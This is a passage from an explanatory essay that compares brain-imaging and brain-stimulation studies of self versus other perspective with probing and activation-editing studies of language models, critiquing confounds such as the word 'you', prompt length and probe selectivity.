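After the brushing, participants played four short word games with the experimenter, such as guessing which of three statements about animals was false. They did this for each combination of view and touch, for a total of 16 games. Later that day they lay in a scanner with their eyes closed and recalled each game 12 times. They were no longer wearing a headset or being brushed, so any difference in brain activity had to come from the memories.

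### What the patterns predicted

Iriye and St. Jacques trained a linear classifier, much like the linear probes used on language models, to predict from a region's activity pattern how the participant had originally experienced the game. They tested the precuneus, the hippocampus and the angular gyrus, an area on the outer surface of the parietal lobe that overlaps with the temporo-parietal junction.

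The table gives Bayes factors for the three areas where the classifier had some success. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data were ten times as probable if accuracy differed from chance as they were if it didn't. A factor of 0.1 means the reverse, and a factor near 1 means that the data were about equally probable either way.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Left precuneus | Right precuneus | Left angular gyrus |
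|---|---|---|---|
| Touch in step or out of step | 40.2 | 12.4 | 53.9 |
| In-body or out-of-body view, all games | 2.76 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| In-body or out-of-body view, touch in step | 0.265 | 0.264 | 8.77 |
| In-body or out-of-body view, touch out of step | 880 | 27.6 | 496 |

Embodiment could be decoded from the precuneus on both sides, but only slightly better than chance. Accuracy in the left precuneus was 53.7%, or about 103 of a participant's 192 recalls, compared with 96 expected from guessing.

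Iriye and St. Jacques could not decode the view alone above chance in any region after correcting for multiple tests, but the Bayes factors for the precuneus were too close to 1 to be evidence that the information was absent. When they split the games by touch, they could decode the view from the precuneus only for games that followed out-of-sync touch, when embodiment was weak. Accuracy was 55.8% in the left precuneus and 54.7% in the right. For games with strong embodiment, the data favoured chance-level accuracy by nearly four to one.

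In their abstract, Iriye and St. Jacques report that the precuneus distinguished the views only with strong embodiment, and Iriye (2025) repeats this when describing the published data in *embodiedPerspective*. But in the paper's results, discussion and conclusion, they report that it did so only with weak embodiment, so the abstract is almost certainly wrong.

It is unclear why weak embodiment should matter. Iriye and St. Jacques suggest that the precuneus is sensitive to the detachment from the body that out-of-body views involve. The precuneus may also reflect people's sense of being "here" more than the camera's position, and that sense may be the same in both views when people feel they have a body at the camera. Either explanation applies only if the two kinds of game really differ, and Iriye and St. Jacques tested each kind separately without reporting a direct comparison.

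Iriye and St. Jacques don't say whether they kept all 12 recalls of a game together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If recalls of the same game were in both sets, the classifier could have learned which games went with which condition without learning anything about embodiment. This shortcut would have been available in every row of the table, including the one where the precuneus did no better than chance, so it may have raised some of the accuracies but doesn't easily explain the differences between them. A probe on a language model can have the same problem if its test examples are too similar to its training examples.

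The study also suggests that the precuneus activity in the earlier imaging results may have been a response to shifting viewpoint rather than to the viewpoint people shifted to. Participants in the study mostly recalled each game from the viewpoint they'd had at the time, so they had no need to shift. In other experiments that Iriye and St. Jacques cite, precuneus activity rose when people shifted from one viewpoint to another within a memory, in either direction. Counting for an avatar, unlike counting for oneself, also requires a shift away from one's own view.

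### Stimulating the precuneus

Researchers can use electrical stimulation to test whether activity in the precuneus affects what people experience. Doctors can pass small currents through electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients while the patients are awake and talking.

*Where in the brain is your sense of self?* (Goldman, 2023) describes a patient who told the Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi that during seizures everything felt unreal, as if it were not happening to him. His seizures began in the front part of the precuneus. *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (Lyu, Parvizi and colleagues, 2023) reports on nine patients with electrodes in and around this area. Stimulating specific sites in the front of the precuneus changed all nine patients' sense of their body or its place in space. Stimulating nearby sites outside the front of the precuneus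 did not, according to *Spatial localization of anterior precuneus for bodily self validated with brain stimulation* (Lyu and Parvizi, 2023). The sites that produced the effect did not respond when patients recalled events from their own lives.

Patients typically felt they were floating when the current was on the right side of the brain and falling when it was on the left. Parvizi told Goldman that he had no idea why the two sides differed. None of the patients reported seeing themselves from outside, and they still felt they were inside their bodies.

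These patients felt a change in how their body was positioned and in whether the world seemed real, but the place they saw from did not move. Although Parvizi describes the bodily self in Stanford Medicine's *Where is ‘I’* as "your first-person perspective on the world around you", the experiment is much weaker evidence that the front of the precuneus represents a spatial viewpoint than that it contributes to a sense of bodily location, for which the evidence is good.

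It also relied on what patients said they felt. Henrik Ehrsson, a neuroscientist who studies bodily illusions, suggested adding behavioural tests in Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*. One test could measure whether stimulation makes patients worse at judging what an avatar can see.

### Neighbouring sites with different effects

Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, pooled 18 years of data from electrical stimulation at 660 sites in 63 patients. The sites were in the precuneus and the cingulate cortex, a long strip of tissue in front of and below the precuneus. The researchers accepted a response only if it recurred when they stimulated the site again and grew stronger with more current. They excluded responses that occurred during seizures or when they only pretended to stimulate.

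About 36% of the sites produced a response. At 103 sites patients felt a sensation or movement in a particular part of the body, and at 84 they had a more complex experience, such as floating or feeling detached from themselves.

The response rate varied greatly between brain networks. The default mode network is a set of regions that are especially active when people daydream or think about their own past. It includes much of the posterior cingulate, which appeared in the own-viewpoint contrast of the avatar experiment. Only 9% or 10% of the sites in this network produced a response, depending on which brain atlas the researchers used, compared with 68% or 58% in a network linked to preparing for action. Sites that produced no response may still do something important. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the default mode network combines information in ways that a small local current can't turn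 into a distinct experience.

Responsive and silent sites were often next to each other. Lyu and colleagues paired responsive sites with silent ones within 5 millimetres in the same patient, then sent single pulses through the electrodes and recorded the effects elsewhere in the brain. Responsive sites had stronger connections with the back of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain that represents the state of the body. Connections with the front of the insula showed no such difference. For sites that produced simple bodily sensations, the comparison within patients included only 15 people and gave p = 0.02 for the insula as a whole, so the exact role of these connections is less certain than the finding that responsive and silent sites are intermixed.

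A patchwork this fine is hard to resolve with brain imaging, because five millimetres is only two or three voxels and averaging across people blurs the map further. Schurz and colleagues used a 20-millimetre radius to match peaks, which could include many sites with different connections and effects, so even experiments with neighbouring peaks may have activated different circuits. However, Lyu and colleagues mostly analysed the precuneus and cingulate cortex together, so it's unclear how finely divided the precuneus is on its own.

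The bodily sense of self involves more than one brain region. Dary and Lopez cite a review of 221 patients in whom electrical stimulation had altered it. The stimulation sites clustered in six areas, one of which was the precuneus.

### Moving the viewpoint itself

Stimulating the temporo-parietal junction can produce the out-of-body view that was missing in the precuneus patients. *Tool-use*, a review of how the brain represents the body, describes a patient who saw her body from outside when Blanke and colleagues stimulated the right junction.

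Weaker stimulation through the scalp can interfere with taking someone else's viewpoint. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction*, van Elk, Duizer and colleagues (2016) asked 45 men which arm an avatar wore a bracelet on. A current meant to increase activity in that region slowed them down, by about half a second when the avatar was turned 180 degrees. It had no detectable effect when they judged from their own viewpoint which side of a cross the bracelet was on.

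The evidence that the current affected only the other's viewpoint is fragile. The researchers had predicted that the current would make the men faster, and the slowing appeared only in the first half of the experiment. The avatar question also took almost twice as long as the other question (1,179 milliseconds against 616), so a current that slowed any difficult task would have given the same result. *Non-invasive stimulation of the social brain* reviews an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the region disrupted perspective-taking. But *Intact embodiment during perspective-taking in older adults* (Roheger, Mäder and colleagues, 2025) found no effect of electrical stimulation in people with an average age of 69, possibly because less of the current reached their brains.

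Roheger and colleagues also tested whether people use their own body to take another's viewpoint. Participants turned their chairs before answering questions about an avatar at a table. They judged left and right from the avatar's position faster when they had already turned in the direction they would have to imagine rotating to reach its seat. Earlier work with the same task found no such benefit when people only had to say whether the avatar could see an object. So Level 2 perspective-taking, but not Level 1, seems to involve imagining one's own body somewhere else.

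If the precuneus responded because people imagined moving their body, Level 2 tasks should activate it most. In the studies that Schurz and colleagues checked, Level 1 tasks did, which counts against a purely bodily account of the avatar result. The sites that make patients feel they are floating may not be the ones that respond when people count from an avatar's perspective.

Even so, a person's own viewpoint usually comes with the feeling of having a body in a particular place, and a brain-imaging contrast between that viewpoint and someone else's can also pick up this feeling. A language model has no body, so it could share at most the part of the human signature that doesn't depend on having one. To find out how large that part is, an experimenter could repeat the avatar count while using touch to vary embodiment, as Iriye and St. Jacques did for memories.

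## Reading stories about oneself and about someone else

Written stories need neither the pictures required for counting for an avatar nor the body required for the brushing illusion, so researchers can give the same sentences to a person in a scanner and to a language model. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) scanned 32 people while they read such stories in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one’s own and others’ attention*.

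The study used 80 stories of about 24 words, each in four versions. The main character was either the reader ("You walk into your closet") or a named person ("Kevin walks into his closet"), and either looked for an object, such as a bright red tie, or just noticed it. Each participant read one version of every story, plus 20 stories in which an object such as a camera or a spotlight replaced the person. After each story, they judged whether a statement about the setting or an object was true.

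The two kinds of story differ in whom they are about, and this difference doesn't quite match any of the three senses of viewpoint. Readers may picture the closet through their own eyes in one version and see Kevin from outside in the other, but the task doesn't require them to. The stories don't require anyone to have a false belief, and the reader's role is the same in both.

The design avoids two problems of the avatar experiment. Participants don't have to count anything, and the two kinds of story seem about equally hard. Participants judged the statements with equal accuracy after both kinds. They were about 50 milliseconds faster after stories about themselves, but this difference was not significant.

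### What the classifiers recovered

Guterstam and colleagues examined six brain regions that earlier studies had linked to mind-reading. For each participant and region, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish stories about the reader from stories about someone else, using nine of the ten scanning runs, then tested it on the remaining run. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Region | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
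|---|---|---|
| Left temporo-parietal junction | 53.0% | 50.1–55.6 |
| Precuneus | 52.7% | 50.4–55.0 |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 52.6% | 50.5–55.0 |
| Left superior temporal sulcus | 52.3% | 50.6–54.1 |
| Right superior temporal sulcus | 51.3% | 48.9–54.1 |
| Right temporo-parietal junction | 51.0% | 48.5–53.4 |

The top four results remained significant after correction for testing six regions. In the precuneus, the classifier correctly labelled about 42 of a participant's 80 stories, compared with the 40 expected from guessing. Each participant read each story only once, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a story from its training data, as it might have done in Iriye and St. Jacques's memory study.

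This may not be the part of the precuneus that responded in the avatar experiment. The measured area was a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres, centred about 20 millimetres from the avatar peak, mostly below it.

In a further test, Guterstam and colleagues trained a classifier on stories about the reader to distinguish looking for an object from noticing one, then tested it on stories about other people. They also did the reverse. Accuracy in the left temporo-parietal junction was 51.9%. If that result is real, the region represents the two kinds of attention partly in the same way for oneself and for others, which is evidence of a shared representation rather than separate ones. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers added the test after seeing their main results. The confidence interval (49.9 to 54.1) also includes chance, so the result doesn't meet their own criterion for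 significance.

### One word gives the answer away

Every story about the reader contains "you" or "your", and no story about anyone else does, so the classifier may have picked up a response to these words. The precuneus is not known for recognising letters, but it may respond to having to keep a new character in mind. A name introduces one, while "you" refers to the same person in 40 stories.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe the same problem with apples. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones don't, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. They propose measuring how much a response reveals about one feature when the other is held fixed:

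$$\text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}$$

Here *s* is the feature of interest (whether the story is about the reader), *r* is the brain response and *n* is the possible confound (whether the story contains "you"). The denominator is the uncertainty about *s* that remains once *n* is known, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty *r* removes. In these stories, *n* completely determines *s*, so both quantities are zero and the ratio is undefined. No analysis of the same data can separate the two explanations, so separating them requires different stories.

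The problem is worse in a language model. A researcher could give a model the 80 stories, record its activations at the last token of each and train a linear probe to identify the ones about "you". The probe could easily reach 99% accuracy, because attention heads can carry information about the word "you" forward to the last token. A text search for "you" would reach 100% without any model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a published study with a similar shortcut, in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task.

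### Controls for the word "you"

An easy precaution is to test the probe on names that were absent from its training stories. This will catch a probe that has learned to associate particular names, such as Kevin and Karen, with other people, but not one that detects the word "you", because the new stories about the reader still contain it.

A better control uses the same words in both conditions. "Kevin watched while you looked for the tie" and "You watched while Kevin looked for the tie" differ only in word order. Adding "While you looked for the tie, Kevin watched" and "While Kevin looked for the tie, you watched" balances the order, since "you" now comes before "Kevin" in one of the two sentences in each condition. A probe would then need information about who did what to identify who was looking.

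Even that could be ordinary grammar, which a model needs for any sentence with two people in it. The researcher should therefore also run the stories with Laura in place of "you". If a probe distinguishes Kevin from Laura as well as it distinguishes Kevin from "you", the result is not evidence of anything special about the self.

Removing "you" from a prompt can make an apparent effect of the self disappear. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined how well models predict their own behaviour, and compared questions about the model itself with questions about a generic subject. When the accompanying description addressed the model as "you", changing the subject of the question shifted the score by 0.08. Rewriting the description in the third person, with the same facts in the same order and a length within 15% of the original, reduced the shift to 0.01. The rewrite also lowered the score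 for the generic question from 0.19 to 0.06, so it made the prompt worse in general, and the only fair comparison is between the two rewritten versions.

The most demanding control is transfer, which means training the probe on one way of referring to the self and testing it on another. For example, the researcher could train the probe on the original stories, then tell the model "Your name is Ada and your neighbour's name is Kevin", or the reverse, before giving it new stories about Ada and Kevin. "Ada walks into her closet" is about the model after one introduction and about its neighbour after the other. A probe that had only learned to detect second-person words like "you" would score 50%, because those words appear equally in both introductions and never in the new stories. In a chat, the researcher would also have to keep the speaker constant, since "you" refers to the model in a user's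 message and to the user in the model's.

Chiou, Cox and Lambon Ralph (2022) used transfer with people in *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*. Their 24 participants judged whether phrases such as "Sincere to friends" described themselves now, themselves ten years earlier, their mother or Queen Elizabeth II. Every phrase appeared with all four, so only the cue naming the person differed. Classifiers distinguished self from other in all eight regions tested.

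To check whether the classifiers were relying on the cue's letters, Chiou and colleagues trained them to distinguish "Present Self" from "Past Self" and tested them on "Mother" and "Queen", then did the reverse. This worked in three regions near the brain's midline and failed in the primary visual and motor cortex. The result is good evidence that those three regions represent how close a person is to oneself, but the test doesn't compare self with other. Chiou and colleagues also made that comparison, by training classifiers on the present self against the mother and testing them on the past self against the Queen. However, both self cues contain the word "Self", so the classifiers could have relied on that word.

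### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by training a second probe of the same kind on arbitrary labels. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so the probe could succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

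$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising the random labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

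A researcher could give each of the 80 stories a random label, apply it to all four versions, train the probe on some versions and test it on the others. If the probe scored 99% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 39 points. It could achieve that high selectivity just by detecting the word "you", because random labels test for memorisation and detecting a single word doesn't require any.

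Control labels have to preserve the shortcut that a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies such a control to probes that might have relied on a step's position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the real labels among steps at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. The original probes beat the new ones in all 50 cases, so they had picked up more than position.

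The equivalent here is to shuffle the labels among stories that refer to the main character with the same word. In the original stories, everything with "you" has the label "self", so shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is zero. In the stories about Ada and Kevin, each name has both labels, so shuffling breaks the link between the label and the model's assigned name. With invented scores, the three calculations are:

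| Stories and control | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories, random label for each story | 99% | 60% | 39 points |
| Original stories, labels shuffled among stories with the same word | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Ada and Kevin stories, labels shuffled among stories with the same name | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The probe with the lowest accuracy provides the best evidence that the model represents which character it is.

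### Why 52.7% and 99% are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that a model with a 99% probe separates self from other much more strongly than a brain with a 52.7% classifier. But accuracy depends on noise as well as on the size of the difference. Suppose a classifier reads one number per story, that its average differs by Δ between the two conditions, and that it varies randomly around each average with standard deviation σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best possible accuracy is

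$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 99% requires a difference of about 4.7 standard deviations, and 52.7% requires about 0.14. Making the noise 34 times larger would therefore lower the accuracy from 99% to 52.7% even if the underlying difference stayed the same.

Brain scans are noisy, each voxel combines the activity of a great many neurons, and the classifiers in the story experiment had only 72 training stories per participant. In the precuneus, they were only about 55% accurate even at telling stories about people from stories about objects, which differ in meaning much more than stories about oneself and someone else. That comparison used half as many stories, though, and having less data can lower accuracy by itself. In *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia*,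 accuracy fell substantially when the researchers reran their analysis with fewer trials. A language model's activations contain no measurement noise, and a researcher can generate as many stories as the probe needs.

Even within one brain, decoding accuracy can be a misleading measure of how strongly a region represents something. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) cites a study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from an area that specialises in motion. It also describes an area of the monkey brain where single-neuron recordings show a strong representation of whose face the animal is seeing, but fMRI decoding could not recover it. So the 52.7% accuracy may reflect a strong representation that the scanner measures badly, and the regions with non-significant results may represent the difference too.

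### Information that nothing reads

Ritchie and colleagues also reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if information can be decoded from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

The case for the dictum is that a linear classifier works roughly like a neuron, which can weight the signals it receives from a region and add them up. If the classifier can extract whom a story is about, a neuron could too, which suggests that the information is in a form the brain can use.

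Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain itself does not use. In one experiment they describe, people had to tell shapes apart, and classifiers could decode each shape's category from two visual areas. In one area, decoding worked only when people answered correctly. In the other, it worked equally well whether they were right or wrong, which suggests that their answers did not depend on the information there.

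Ritchie and colleagues want decoding results to predict behaviour through a psychological model, for example by showing that people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from the classifier's boundary. Pohl and colleagues require more. They treat the claim that the brain uses the decoded information as a causal one, for which the best evidence comes from changing the brain activity directly. The story experiment can't provide even the behavioural evidence, because its questions were about settings and objects, and participants could answer all of them without registering whether a story was about themselves.

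The dictum is easier to defend for language models. An attention head starts by computing weighted sums of activations, much as a linear probe does, so the resemblance, which is speculative for neurons, is part of a transformer's design. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that linear probes succeed because of this architecture, and cites studies in which researchers steered models using the directions that probes found. So if a probe succeeds, the next layer could in principle extract the same information in one step.

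That answers the worry that the information is in an unusable form, but it doesn't show that any part of the model uses it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found that a probe can read information at a layer where changing it has almost no effect. They gave Llama-3.3-70B conversations in which a partner's level of expertise was apparent only from how the partner wrote. At layer 8 of 80, a probe identified which of four levels the partner had with 79% accuracy (chance is 25%). Yet when they added the activation difference between an expert and a less expert partner at that layer, the effect on the last layer was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that the whole difference reached the last layer. At layer 36 the effect was 0.86, although by layer 40 the probe was close to chance.

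The evidence from the later layers is less convincing, because Okamoto and Sarti measured the effect with another probe at the last layer, and a change made closer to that layer goes through less processing before it is measured. But the early-layer result doesn't depend on that probe alone, since changes at layer 8 also barely affected the model's most likely next words. The study covers one model and 28 artificial conversations, so it shows that information a probe can read at a given layer can go unused there, but not how often this happens.

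### A first-person advantage that followed prompt length

Comparisons between self and other can also go wrong if the two prompts differ in length. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, the researchers added a vector associated with a concept such as bread to the model's activations. One model, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses when the vector was added at the most favourable layer, and in none of 30 trials without an injection.

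For comparison, the model read a conversation between a researcher and another model and judged whether that other model had received an injection, while the vector was still in its own activations. When Lederman and Mahowald added the vector at early layers, Qwen reported an injection in itself much more often than in the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own internal states.

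But the prompt about the other model was much longer, because it contained the whole conversation. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote equally long prompts about "yourself", reports of an injection fell to about the level for the other model. A short prompt about another model raised the reports, though they often remained significantly below those for the model itself. Some of the first-person advantage may therefore be real, but Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident that it shows direct access, partly because the short prompt introduced an unfamiliar third role into the conversation. They still find that, at some layers, the models detect injections more often than the controls can explain.

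Guterstam and colleagues matched the average number of words in the two kinds of story. A researcher testing a language model would need to match the number of tokens. An uncommon name can take several tokens where "you" takes one, so a probe could learn to tell the stories apart by length.

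## Decoding a character's belief from a language model

In the stories about closets and ties, the reader's belief never differed from the character's. Zhu and colleagues used stories in which the two beliefs differ, and looked for separate representations of them in two models with about seven billion parameters each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Other groups have since tried similar probes on larger models and on video, and have begun to work out what a model does when asked what a character believes.

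### Oat milk or almond milk

In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues ended each version with one of two statements and labeled each statement separately for whether Noor believes it and whether it is true.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Does Noor believe it? | Is it true? |
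|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

They call the second label the "oracle" label, after an imaginary spectator who knows everything. The two labels are independent. A probe that tracked only the truth would always be right about Noor's belief when she sees the swap and always wrong when she doesn't, so it would score 50%.

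Many of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads tracked the truth, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers scored over 80%. Those scores are slightly inflated, because the highest of a thousand noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, the best head scored 78.3%. Its accuracy was almost as high when the character was mistaken (76.2%) as when she was right (80.7%), so it wasn't just tracking the truth.

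Zhu and colleagues also trained a joint probe on each head to identify which of the table's four rows applied. The probe on the best head was 79.0% accurate. Guessing would give 25%, but 50% is the fairer baseline, because a probe could reach that on a head that encoded the truth perfectly and nothing about Noor.

### Editing the activations

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by having them choose between two answers about what the character believes, with and without activation edits. The edits shifted the activations of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model wrote its answer. Without edits, Mistral was right 95% of the time when the character's belief was true but only 33% when it was false, so it mostly answered with what was true in the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" means the model got both versions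 of a story right.

| Direction of the edit | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| "This is false" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
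| "The character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last direction, from the joint probe, doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs, while the random direction left it at 33%. The direction the probes used to decode only the character's belief had almost no effect.

The "both" columns matter because pushing a model towards outdated beliefs raises its false-belief score even if its answers don't depend on what the character saw. Mistral's score for both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so its answers did fit the stories better. DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 38%, less than with the random direction. The edit seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to give the outdated answer whether or not the character had seen the change.

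Some of Mistral's gain may also come from correcting the format of its answers. Zhu and colleagues list the stories in which the edit corrected the model's answer. In three of the first eight, the unedited model had stated the right belief but given the wrong letter. For example, it correctly wrote that a chef believes his tomatoes are ripe, but labelled the answer "b" instead of "a".

### Larger models and other wordings

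Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models from two families, Pythia and Llama-2, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed whole layers instead of single heads. Probes for the character's belief were generally more accurate in larger models, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in the similarly sized Pythia-12B. Training a model to follow instructions or hold conversations also raised accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, though it made little difference in Llama-2-70B.

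The probes for the truth scored 95% even in the smallest Pythia model, and in most models they worked from the first few layers.

Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the wording in four ways. They put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or stated what the character had believed at the start. Only the last change made the probes for the character's belief more accurate. The other three generally made them less accurate, even though specifying the end of the story should have removed an ambiguity. The probes for the truth stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher throughout.

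A single probe score may not show how well a model represents someone's belief. Bortoletto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the representations are not a by-product of spurious correlations, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. That control rules out memorisation, but the probes could still be relying on shortcuts in the text.

### Characters behind doors

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that process video as well as text. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with written descriptions. Two characters move around a three-room grid, and a closed door blocks a character's view of what happens behind it. As in Noor's story, a character may or may not find out about a change.

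The researchers trained probes on every attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. Probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards could separate correct from incorrect accounts of a character's belief. But the "incorrect" examples could contain the wrong character's view of the events, the wrong conclusion about the belief, or both. A probe could therefore succeed partly by detecting a mismatch between the video and the perspective, without tracking what the character believed.

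Edits along the probes' directions raised most scores, but the most striking result contains an error or an unexplained change in scoring. With video and text, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 60.4% on true beliefs and from 97.0% to 97.4% on false ones. It must therefore have got both versions right in at least 57.8% of pairs (60.4 + 97.4 − 100), but Li, Liu and colleagues report 31.2%. Their main results also lack the random-direction control that Zhu and colleagues used, so they are weaker evidence that these models use the decoded information.

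The unedited models show why a false-belief score is hard to interpret alone. Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief questions. It answered as if the character had missed the change even when the door was open. People answered 99.9% of both kinds correctly.

### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can locate information about a belief without explaining how the model arrives at it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies many of the steps in models of up to 405 billion parameters. In the paper's stories, two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

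In their account, the model first marks each person, container and drink by order of appearance. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for "second drink". When asked the question, the model uses Carla and the cup to find that mark, then uses the mark to fetch the word "coffee". If the story adds that Carla can see what Bob does, the model creates another mark that lets it include Bob's action in what Carla believes.

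The best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. The first story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the answer to its question was "coffee". The answer to the second story's question was "tea", the first drink mentioned there. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because they had copied the finished answer. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the first story, so these layers must have carried something like "the first drink" and not yet the name of one.

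In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied where a model separates a belief from the facts. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," then asked about Anna or about the cup. In models from three families, they searched for small sets of directions in the activations that controlled the colour in the answer when the values along them were copied from another example.

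The directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, where their effect was 87% to 95% as large. The models therefore seem to store the cup's true colour and the colour Anna believes it to be in the same format. The distinction between them appeared at the end of the question, where copying a different set of directions switched the answer between the two colours in every test. Removing the "belief" directions from one model lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions changed almost nothing.

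In one of the models, edits to the colour directions affected belief and reality alike, but a linear probe on the colour word still identified which of the two the colour belonged to with 100% accuracy. Wording mattered less than it had for Bortoletto and colleagues. Directions that Steele and colleagues found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", though they tested this in only one model.

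A model could track a character's beliefs without using a process specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared beliefs with photographs, the usual control in brain-imaging studies of false beliefs, and with computer code. In the programming language Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name for the same list gives the new values. In all three cases, the model has to work out whether something still reflects an earlier state.

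Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of each of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on the answer. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with that for photographs and at 0.87 with that for code. For beliefs, photographs and code separately, they then calculated the average difference in activations between outdated and up-to-date examples, and added it to the heads that mattered most for beliefs. On questions about beliefs, adding the photograph difference shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 on the model's internal scale, slightly more than adding the belief difference did (20.9). Even the code difference had a large effect (15.6).

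Transfer from beliefs to photographs and code was weaker. On questions about photographs, the difference from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own difference, and on questions about code it had 36%. Some of the processing may still be specific to beliefs, and the stories were simple. But the direction that doubled Mistral's false-belief score, "the character believes this and it is false", could well be this same general signal for an outdated copy. If so, Zhu and colleagues' edit made the model report what used to be true, and the result depended little on any representation of Noor's mind.

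### Whose view the "oracle" represents

These experiments test whether a model separates a character's belief from the facts of a story. Zhu and colleagues define the oracle as an omniscient spectator, but they also make the stronger claim that the success of the oracle probes shows that the model represents "its own belief status". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this interpretation and connects it to the distinction between self and other.

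There is a reasonable case for treating the truth in the story as a stand-in for what the model believes. Someone who reads that the coworker swapped the milk will believe that the pitcher contains almond milk. If a model has any beliefs about the story, this is presumably one of them.

Zhu and colleagues use what is true in the story as a stand-in for what the model believes, so they label the statement about almond milk as true whether or not the model believes it. In each story, an event changes the initial situation, and the true statement describes the later situation. A probe could therefore find the right label just by detecting which of the two situations the statement describes. The 95% accuracy in a model with only 70 million parameters makes this simpler explanation more plausible, although it doesn't prove it.

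The stories also contain nothing about the model. The narrator describes Noor in the third person, and there is no user whose view the model could confuse with its own. "Reality" in the experiment with Anna's cup has the same limitation, because the model's only information about the cup comes from the text, which describes it as red.

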